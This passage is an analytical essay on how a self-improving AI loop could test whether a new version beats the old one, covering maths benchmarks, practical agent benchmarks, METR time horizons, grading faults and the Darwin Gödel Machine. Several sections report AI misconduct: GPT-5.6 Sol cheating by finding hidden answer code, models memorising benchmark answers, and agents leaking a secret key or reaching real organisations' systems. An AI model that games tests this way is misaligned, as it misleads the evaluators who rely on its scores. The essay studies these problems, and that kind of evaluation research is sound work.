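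Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally leaves them out of the score, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 right answers out of 41. If it is the incumbent, a candidate can gain at most one more problem, or 2.4 percentage points, however much better it is. A gate that required a gain of 3 points could therefore never promote anything. If the incumbent has a 40 in 41 chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, an exact copy of it would get all 41 right by luck about 36 per cent of the time. A gate that accepted any higher score would therefore often promote a version that was no better.

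The gate could keep using the old problems by comparing how much time or money each version spends on them, much as jacobt penalized computing steps. A candidate that solves the same 40 problems in half the time or for half the money is an improvement. However, the test would then measure efficiency on problems the system can already solve, not whether the candidate can solve harder ones.

A gate compares two versions, so it needs problems that one of them might solve and the other might not. A saturated benchmark has few such problems, but it is still useful for describing the state of AI. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in an Epoch AI podcast that it shows what AI systems can now do.

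A developer's access to the problems can also spoil the comparison. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This does not show that OpenAI trained its models on those problems, but they can't be assumed to have been kept out of training when they are used to judge a new OpenAI model.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties. No answer exists for a model to memorise, and the hardest ones may stay unsolved through many generations of a system. But solutions to them are hard to mark. One method is to choose problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. Epoch AI did this in a set called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and don't fit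 this format. Epoch AI also estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in the set are impossible because the required object doesn't exist. The checking programs are also for sale, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on the set lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, asks for formal proofs instead. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026, and these became 68 conjectures written in Lean. A system has to prove or disprove each one. A program checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement, without extra assumptions or altered definitions.

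Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, disproving one for 218 dollars and proving the other for 247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

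With so few successes, the test is a coarse measure. Claude Fable 5.1 is a newer version of Claude Fable 5, the kind of pair a gate has to compare, and both scored zero. Even a lead of two problems to none is weak evidence. If each of two problems was solved by only one of two equally good systems, the chance that a particular system solved both is one in four.

Repeated attempts reduce the part played by luck. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems in every further attempt that Epoch AI made, so its success on them was no accident. With larger budgets and varied set-ups, it also solved three others, but only in some attempts:

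| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost at least 300 dollars. With a limit of 700 dollars, the same model might therefore have solved between two and five problems, and the gate's result depends on the budget as well as the model. Greater precision is expensive, since the official run cost roughly 20,000 dollars and all the attempts together cost more than 220,000.

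A longer list of easier problems would give finer scores. Adamczewski and Bloom mention OEIS Open, a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, but the significance of those conjectures is uncertain. A list of difficult problems can also include several on the same topic. Seven of the problems on Bloom's list concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. One new idea might solve all seven and raise the score by 10 percentage points, although Bloom would find this surprising.

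The scores also depend on skill at writing formal proofs. An OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Much of that code derived a known result that was missing from Lean's library. A candidate that is better at finding arguments but no better at formalising them might score no higher than the incumbent.

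An unsolved problem becomes less useful as a test once it is solved, because later models may train on the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI removes any problem solved before a model's training data ends, and compares all models on the rest. In a self-improvement loop, the incumbent may solve a problem itself, and a candidate trained on the incumbent's work may then remember the solution. The gate then has to remove that problem, which leaves fewer problems for the next decision.

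### Whether mathematics and code can imitate any test

Chojecki offers a mathematical reason for relying on such problems. He calls a set of tasks with a scoring rule a *battery*, and proves that a battery built from mathematics and coding tasks can come as close as desired to any other. If $F_B(\theta)$ is system $\theta$'s score on the original battery $B$, then for every allowance $\epsilon$ there is a mathematics and coding battery $B'$ with

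$$|F_B(\theta) - F_{B'}(\theta)| < \epsilon$$

for every system $\theta$ under consideration.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that, for each task, some finite list of answers includes nearly everything any of the systems will produce. A limit on the length of answers guarantees this. The second is that the overall score changes only slightly when the scores on individual tasks change slightly, which excludes a rule that gives full credit at a pass mark and none just below it.

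Suppose that the original test asks for a reply to an angry customer, which an examiner marks from 0 to 1. The proof replaces it in three steps:

1. Make a finite list of replies that covers all but a small fraction $\delta$ of what any system will write.
2. For each reply on the list, define a "coding problem" that consists of submitting exactly that text. A program compares the two texts and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
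3. Multiply each of these results by the examiner's mark for that reply, and add them up.

A reply on the list now gets the examiner's mark, and any other reply gets zero, so a system's average score changes by at most $\delta$.

This argument about scoring is correct, but it does not show that programming ability is a proxy for other abilities. The new battery changes only how the computer calculates the mark, so the system still has to write to the customer and never has to write a working program. The examiner also still has to supply the marks. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, there are about $10^{143}$ possible replies of 100 characters, far too many for anyone to mark. Chojecki concludes that compact sets of coding tasks could eventually replace much of the broader material used to train AI, but the proof does not make this more likely.

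The same paper proves that mathematics alone cannot imitate every test. A proof checker gives zero to anything that isn't a proof, so it cannot distinguish a polite reply from a rude one. If the original test scores one reply 0 and the other 1, any battery of pure mathematics will give both the same score and be wrong by at least half a point on one of them. Chojecki's argument for using mathematics is that it can be marked reliably.

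### What training on mathematics does to other abilities

Experiments can show whether real systems that get better at mathematics also get better at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models trained to reason. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

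To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives percentage scores for the starting model, a version that imitated solutions with long written reasoning, and the version trained by reinforcement learning.

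| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
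| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

A gate that tested only mathematics would accept either trained version. The one trained by supervised fine-tuning gained 22 points in mathematics but became much worse at following instructions and almost lost the ability to detect false statements. The two versions are only 4 points apart in mathematics, but on the last four tests the fine-tuned version averages 21.1 and the other averages 53.2.

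Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, which is evidence for transfer. The size of the effect is less certain. The planning score rose by 55 points, but from a very low start, and some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. The average gain on science, programming and medicine was under 10 points, compared with 26 in mathematics.

The low starting score also distorts the *Transferability Index* that Huan and colleagues use to summarise their results. The index divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. A third version, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for the version trained with reinforcement learning. The third version hardly improved in mathematics and got worse at programming and medicine.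 Its index is high because a large relative gain in planning is divided by a small gain in mathematics. A gate would work better with the separate scores.

Huan and colleagues think supervised fine-tuning does more damage than reinforcement learning because it changes more of the model's behaviour. When they asked for an email resigning from a job, the fine-tuned model chose different words from the original model at 158 points, often using expressions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long calculation. The model trained by reinforcement learning did so at only 14 points.

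#### Later results

Later studies mostly support the finding that the training method matters, but they disagree about how far the gains extend. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed performance outside mathematics less than supervised fine-tuning did, though the gains there were limited. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved small Qwen models at logical reasoning and programming. Both skills are closely related to mathematics, so the result is little evidence about whether conversation or common sense would improve.

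*ROSS* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model trained on mathematics improved on every non-mathematical test it was given, including programming and following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions led to even better results on three of those tests. The model had written these solutions itself, so the harm that Huan and colleagues found may come from imitating another model's style rather than from supervised fine-tuning itself.

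*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) adds that the subject of the training questions may matter less than the teacher. In its experiments, a teacher model that was good at mathematics guided student models as they answered questions about programming or science. The students generally got better at mathematics, though none of the questions were about it. A candidate trained only on mathematics might therefore have learned other things too.

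Two other results are less favourable to a mathematical gate. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it trained on, but its scores on logic and puzzles rose mainly when it trained on those subjects. A higher mathematics score could therefore follow from almost any training, and would be weak evidence that other abilities had improved. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to prove theorems with the help of a textbook. Models that learned to look things up themselves also improved at some tasks outside mathematics, but those given fixed passages did worse than the starting model on a test of searching for information.

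Most of these experiments used Qwen models far smaller than the leading systems, and all of them trained a model on a narrow set of tasks. A candidate trained on more data of every kind might well improve at everything together, as the correlations between benchmarks suggest. The experiments apply most directly to a loop in which the proposer trains candidates for mathematics because the gate tests it. Burnham suggests checking for narrow training with a test developers have little reason to care about, such as chess puzzles. A general reasoner capable of very hard mathematics should be able to work through these puzzles, but he says models have made only halting progress on them.

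### What a mathematical test leaves out

Somebody else has chosen every problem in these tests, and finding a good problem is a separate skill. Burnham says he has been unimpressed by the unsolved problems AI systems suggest for a benchmark, and that having the idea is the main bottleneck. His colleague Tom Adamczewski also had trouble getting good suggestions for software tasks, though he found newer models better. A system that builds its own successor would have to decide which of its weaknesses to work on, and a higher score on Bloom's list does not show that it can do this.

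A mathematics problem also contains, or refers to, everything needed to solve it, but a user who reports that "the page is broken" may not say which page or what happened just before. A good engineer asks a question, checks the logs, or makes a cautious change that is easy to undo. FrontierMath doesn't reward any of this. It gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so a model that doesn't know the answer scores at least as well by guessing as by saying so.

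A system's result on mathematical problems depends little on how well it deals with other people. Lean will accept a proof that no mathematician could read. First Proof's referees also judged how clearly the system explained its argument and whether its citations were accurate, and they could ask for revisions. But they did not test whether a system could find out what a customer wanted or persuade a colleague to change a plan.

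Finally, the system mostly doesn't have to judge when its work is finished. In the Erdős benchmark, it continues until the checker accepts its proof or the budget runs out. In FrontierMath, the model has some choice about when to submit, but it must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Someone repairing software has no checker for the whole job. The program may pass its tests and still have a fault they don't cover, so the repairer has to decide whether to keep looking or release the program.

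## Real-world tasks as the test

Practical tasks can measure abilities that mathematical tests leave out, such as asking for missing information and noticing changes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a benchmark of 108 computer tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, picking out the right amounts from receipts and bank records, and entering them in an old web portal. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, an email arrives that changes the claim, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can explain.

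To submit the claim correctly, the agent must notice the email, ask the user about the inconsistency, and check the form before sending it. Agents in the OSWorld 2.0 experiments carried out individual steps well, but they forgot stated constraints, missed messages and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on correcting mistakes.

The length of a task also matters. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Leading models scored 79 to 83 per cent on the original tasks, but the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6 per cent of the new ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. A gate that used only short tasks could not show whether a candidate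 had become better at long ones.

Practical ability is itself a collection of abilities. On tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 and Opus 4.7 scored 43.9. On tasks where the agent has to consult the user, Opus 4.7 led 52.0 to 43.1, although there were only six such tasks. A designer who tests "real-world performance" therefore still has to choose how much weight to give each ability.

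### What it costs to test on real work

The most direct test is to give the new version real jobs. Suppose a company splits its repair requests evenly between the current version, which completes 60 per cent, and the new version, which completes 63 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs about 4,100 requests for each version. If each version handles 50 requests a day, the test takes almost 12 weeks.

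Testing both versions on the same sample, as Legg and Veness advise, would reduce that number, but this is hard to do with real customers. Once one version has answered a complaint, the other cannot answer it under the same conditions.

The candidate can also do damage during the test. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent published a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. These accidents happened on test machines, but in several evaluations in 2026, AI agents reached the systems of real organisations.

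A simulated workplace makes testing safer and easier to repeat. XLANG Lab built a simulated user that answers questions and its own versions of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank. The examiner can reset everything and give the next version the same task. But this takes a lot of human work, since two people complete each task to check that it is fair.

Running the test is also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about 72 dollars a task, or roughly 7,800 dollars for all 108, and the score from a single run depends a lot on chance. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of completing each task, independently of the others, its score has a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 by only 2.4 points. Comparing the two models task by task removes some of the noise, and repeated runs remove more, but each run adds to the cost.

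### Full completion and partial credit

A task in OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the claim contains the right amount. The benchmark reports both the share of tasks on which a model passes every checkpoint and the model's average partial credit. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and averaged 54.8 per cent partial credit. Comparing one model's full completion rate with another's partial credit would be misleading, because the two figures measure different things.

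Partial credit and full completion can differ widely. If an agent passes each of 27 checkpoints with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it completes the whole task 25 per cent of the time. Raising that probability to 0.97 adds 2 percentage points to its average partial credit and 19 to its rate of full completion, which reaches 44 per cent.

The two scores can also rank systems in opposite orders. The table compares two pairs of systems, the second from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work.

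| Test | System | Partial credit (%) | Full completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-5.5 | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9 | 18.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | RSIAgent | 84.8 | 50.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 82.3 | 52.2 |

A gate based on partial credit would choose GPT-5.5 and RSIAgent, while one based on full completion would choose Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra. Which score is better depends on the work. A half-finished video edit may save an editor several hours, but an expense claim with one wrong amount may be sent back.

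*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improving system built from openly available models. One agent proposes practice tasks in an unfamiliar program, a second attempts them, and a third checks the results. The second agent then saves what it has learned to a memory, while the models' weights stay the same. After practice, the system's partial credit on 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks rose from 72.0 to 79.0 per cent, and its full completions rose from 31 to 35. On the 67 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, it completed 34, up from 33.

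Zhu and colleagues claim that practice enabled the open models to outperform GPT-6. On Agents' Last Exam, the open models earned more partial credit than GPT-6 Astra but did not complete more tasks than it did (35). On OSWorld 2.0, the researchers had only a partial score for GPT-6 Astra, and they copied most of the rival scores from other reports. The system used the target task to guide its choice of practice, so the gains are not evidence of improvement on held-out tasks.

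### How to compute a time horizon

METR measures practical ability in units of human working time. A model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model should complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the calculation:

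1. METR measures or estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

The curve can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

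where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 73 per cent of one-hour tasks and 27 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times out of five, is 46 minutes.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. Better results on hard tasks can therefore lower the 80 per cent horizon, as METR (2026) points out. If a candidate does better on long tasks and just as well on short ones, the best-fitting curve might now have $h = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The 50 per cent horizon has then doubled to four hours, but the 80 per cent horizon has fallen from 46 minutes to 35, so a gate that used the 80 per cent horizon would reject this candidate.

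The forum post *How to game the METR plot* gives an example of a poor fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted curve. METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. A commenter replied that the evidence for rapid progress includes six years of earlier models and similar trends in other data. This defends the long-term trend well, but it does not help a gate compare two particular versions.

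METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, it had measured how long humans take on only five and used estimates for the rest. Small decisions in the analysis now matter more because recent models succeed on most of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on early models. If a gate compared an incumbent's figure from before the correction with a candidate's figure from after it, the correction could hide a real gain.

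#### How cheating changes the result

METR (2026) had a larger problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

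| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the incumbent's horizon were 20 hours, the first rule would reject GPT-5.6 Sol and the other two would accept it. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

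METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring whether a model does what users ask, because a user who wants a repair gains nothing from a stolen answer. But counting cheating this way can underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the problem honestly. It also applies only to the cheating that METR detects, so a candidate that hid its cheating better would get a higher score.

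### Faults in the grading

Practical tasks usually have many acceptable answers, and an automatic grader may recognise only some of them. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3 per cent, were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in the other seven the task was broken. One task required the agent to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

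The error rate varied from none of 24 verdicts on one benchmark to five of 23 on two others. Dong and colleagues did not check any attempts marked as successes, so their audit does not measure how often these benchmarks accept bad work.

#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from real software projects. A model gets the description of a bug and the project's code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 problems, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI chose problems that were giving a model trouble, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 problems alone mean that at least 16 per cent of the benchmark is flawed.

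Some tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention, so a correct repair that gave the function any other name failed. Other tests were too broad. One problem described a single fault, but its tests also covered two more that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for some problems. A gate could therefore promote a candidate for having a better memory. A candidate that solved five fewer ordinary problems than the incumbent but had memorized the answers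 to ten faulty ones would score higher.

#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

Some of these faults make a task too hard, such as an overly strict test that rejects correct work. Others make it too easy, such as a test that covers too little and accepts an incomplete repair. Too little coverage was the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the review with AI agents. The best score by any model had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the model with the top score must have passed at least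 75 of the broken ones. It may have inferred unstated requirements, remembered the answers, or submitted incomplete repairs that the tests accepted.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks that were too easy to pass, so the two audits may not disagree by much. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

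Grading mistakes do less harm if they affect both versions equally. A broken task that neither version can pass wastes money but does not favour either one. A grader that rejects valid but unexpected solutions does more harm, because a better candidate may find more of them.

### Paid and professional work

Tests of other professional work rarely have an automatic grader. Burnham, in the Epoch AI podcast, describes three such tests that use different methods.

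| Test | Kind of work | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained tasks from a range of office jobs, most of which end in a document | People judge the result |
| Remote Labor Index | Jobs from the freelance website Upwork, mostly multimedia | People judge whether the customer would have accepted the result |
| APEX-Agents | Corporate law, consulting and investment banking | A language model applies a detailed list of criteria |

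When Burnham described the two benchmarks, models scored close to the maximum on GDPval but very far below it on the Remote Labor Index. A gate that used GDPval would soon be unable to measure further improvement, and one that used the Remote Labor Index might not detect any for several versions.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. GDPval tasks come with all the necessary documents and usually require a written report, which suits a language model. Remote Labor Index tasks often require something visual. In one test case, a model had to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob. A human grader can reject a blob at a glance, but Burnham expects grading to get harder as the results improve. A gate requires finer judgement because the incumbent and the candidate will often make similar mistakes.

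METR has also started to test work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its November results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Progress continued on tasks with automatic checks, so a gate limited to such tasks would not have detected the models' weakness in judgement.

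### From test scores to useful results

Even when a repair is correct, somebody still has to accept it, include it in a release, and persuade users to install it. Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench repairs that automatic graders accept.

The later steps can reduce the benefit further. Suppose a new version of a coding system lets programmers write three times as much code, but they publish only 1.5 times as many releases, and downloads stay the same. A gate that measured code output would greatly overestimate the effect on releases. Counting releases is better, but a release that nobody downloads may be worth very little.

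Individual speed can also be a poor guide to a whole company's progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but warned that this estimate might be too high because it came from tasks that are easy to check.

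In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He attributes the gap to a selection effect, because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and these are tidier than most work.

Data from real use has a selection effect, because people tend to give harder jobs to a system they trust more. A better version may therefore succeed no more often than the old one. A comparison based on this data would have to assign jobs to the two versions at random or adjust for the jobs' difficulty.

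### Whether a system can improve without deployment

A self-improving system could avoid all these delays by practising and testing itself entirely inside a data centre. Reed argues that this would not produce a system that is superhuman in most fields, even if AI took over all of AI research.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. For most work, AI companies have descriptions of the job but no record of the steps in doing it. He compares training on the descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the written code is the work itself. In other fields, an isolated system would raise its scores on its own tests without getting better at the work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

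One reply is that future systems may learn from far less data. Reed answers that this does not help when there is no data at all, and he thinks there is none for deciding which of several drone designs would be most useful to Ukraine. He admits that he is partly guessing about what data the companies have.

Another reply is that the system could simulate the work. Reed objects that the system could not tell whether it was improving at a task it did not yet understand, and that some information does not exist until people make choices in a market. For example, nobody knows whether customers will buy a new product until somebody offers it to them. The second objection applies to products and negotiations, but much less to work whose result does not depend on what people want. For instance, an automated test can check whether a repaired program still crashes.

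A system might also leave the data centre with no knowledge of a job and learn it quickly once it starts work. Reed doubts that researchers could find the best way to learn without a varied set of real problems on which to compare methods. RSIAgent is some evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar program by practising in it, without humans marking its work. But RSIAgent had access to the program and knew the target task, so it did not learn in isolation.

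The usefulness of current coding agents also counts somewhat against Reed. Burnham says they help with many tasks that do not closely resemble the published benchmarks. But he adds that AI companies may have trained them on many more kinds of task than outsiders can see, in which case they generalise less than they appear to.

Reed concedes the limit on his argument that matters most for a self-improvement loop. An AI company is its own customer for programming, so it can see every day whether a new version is better at building software. His argument therefore allows for rapid improvement in AI research. The difficulty arises when the gate treats that improvement as evidence about medicine, management or war, because somebody has to let a candidate try those tasks to find out whether it is better at them.

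### Mathematical and practical tests compared

| | Mathematical tests | Practical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A proof checker always gives the same verdict, but a short list of hard problems gives coarse scores | Graders disagree or reject good work, and estimates for long tasks have wide ranges |
| Cost | Marking needs little human work, though attempts at hard problems are expensive | People have to build the workplace, check the tasks and often grade the results |
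| Coverage | Reasoning about fully stated problems | Also finding information, asking questions, and noticing changes, but only in the kinds of work included |
| Ease of gaming | A false proof is hard to pass off, but a model can memorise published answers | A model can memorise answers, exploit the test environment, or satisfy a check without doing the job |

Mathematics problems do not always cost less to run than real-world tasks. The official run of the Erdős problems cost more than twice as much as running Opus 4.8 on all of OSWorld 2.0. Mathematics does save human work, and the saving grows with the number of versions a gate has to compare.

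Designers can make a practical task almost as precise as a mathematical one by specifying it completely. Epoch AI and METR did this in MirrorCode, a test in which the system has to write a copy of an existing program. The system can read the documentation and run the original program any number of times, but cannot see the source code. A computer then compares the outputs of the two programs. In the hardest task that models could definitely complete, the original program has about 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guesses that an engineer working without AI would need several weeks to copy it.

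MirrorCode measures whether a system can carry out a large piece of work without losing track of what it is doing. The original program completely specifies what the copy should do, which makes the grading precise and hard to dispute. But it also means the system never has to find out what a user wants, which is much of what the expense claim tests.

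## The ability to build the next version as the test

A gate could judge a candidate by how well it improves systems, since each version in a self-improvement loop exists partly to produce the next one. Suppose a software-repair system fixes 60 per cent of faults. Candidate X fixes 66 per cent, and the best successor it can build fixes 67 per cent. Candidate Y fixes only 62 per cent, but it keeps good records of what it has tried, and its best successor fixes 75 per cent. The gate would select X if it compared only the candidates' own repair rates, but Y if it compared their successors' rates.

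### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that an intelligence explosion does not depend on any general measure of intelligence. His argument needs only two premises:

1. Some capacity, G, amplifies itself. A system with more G than its maker can build a system with more G again, and the gains stay at least proportionate.
2. Other capacities that people care about, H, rise with G, at least loosely.

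G might be the ability to design AI systems, and H might be scientific ability. If both premises are true, an explosion in G leads to an explosion in H, and nobody has to combine different abilities into a single score.

The first premise requires proportionate gains because shrinking gains may add up to little. If every version has 10 per cent more G than the one before, G doubles within eight generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, G never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

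The second premise matters because G could grow without benefiting anyone. For example, each program in a series could be excellent at writing the next one and incapable of anything else. Chalmers listed a lack of correlation between G and H as a possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers's argument does not provide a criterion for a gate, because "good at building better systems" still leaves open what the systems should be better at. G also can't be observed directly, so a gate usually tests some H, such as programming, and infers G from the result. This inference requires a gain in H to be evidence of a gain in G, whereas Chalmers's argument requires gains in G to bring gains in H. If a candidate has memorised the answers to a programming test, its higher score is not evidence of a gain in G, but Chalmers's argument is unaffected.

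### The regress

Taken literally, the criterion can never be used to reach a verdict. Version 2 is good only if it can build a good version 3, version 3 is good only if it can build a good version 4, and so on without end.

The test can stop after a few generations, but it still requires building many versions. If every version gets ten attempts at a successor, looking three generations ahead means building 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 versions to judge one candidate. The last generation also needs a different kind of test, because it has no successors to judge it by.

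The gate could use that different test from the start. Building a successor takes skills such as writing code to an exact specification and finding faults, and the gate can test these on ordinary tasks with checkable results. This avoids the regress if success on those tasks correlates closely enough with success at building successors. Several recent systems rely on this correlation, and their results give some idea of how strong it is.

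### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started their self-rewriting coding system with one simple agent, made of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights never changed, so the system could improve only its harness. It keeps an *archive* of versions instead of a single incumbent, and each round has four steps:

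1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random. A high score raises a version's chances, and having many working children lowers them, but no version's chance falls to zero.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
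4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, the strongest versions then attempted another 140.

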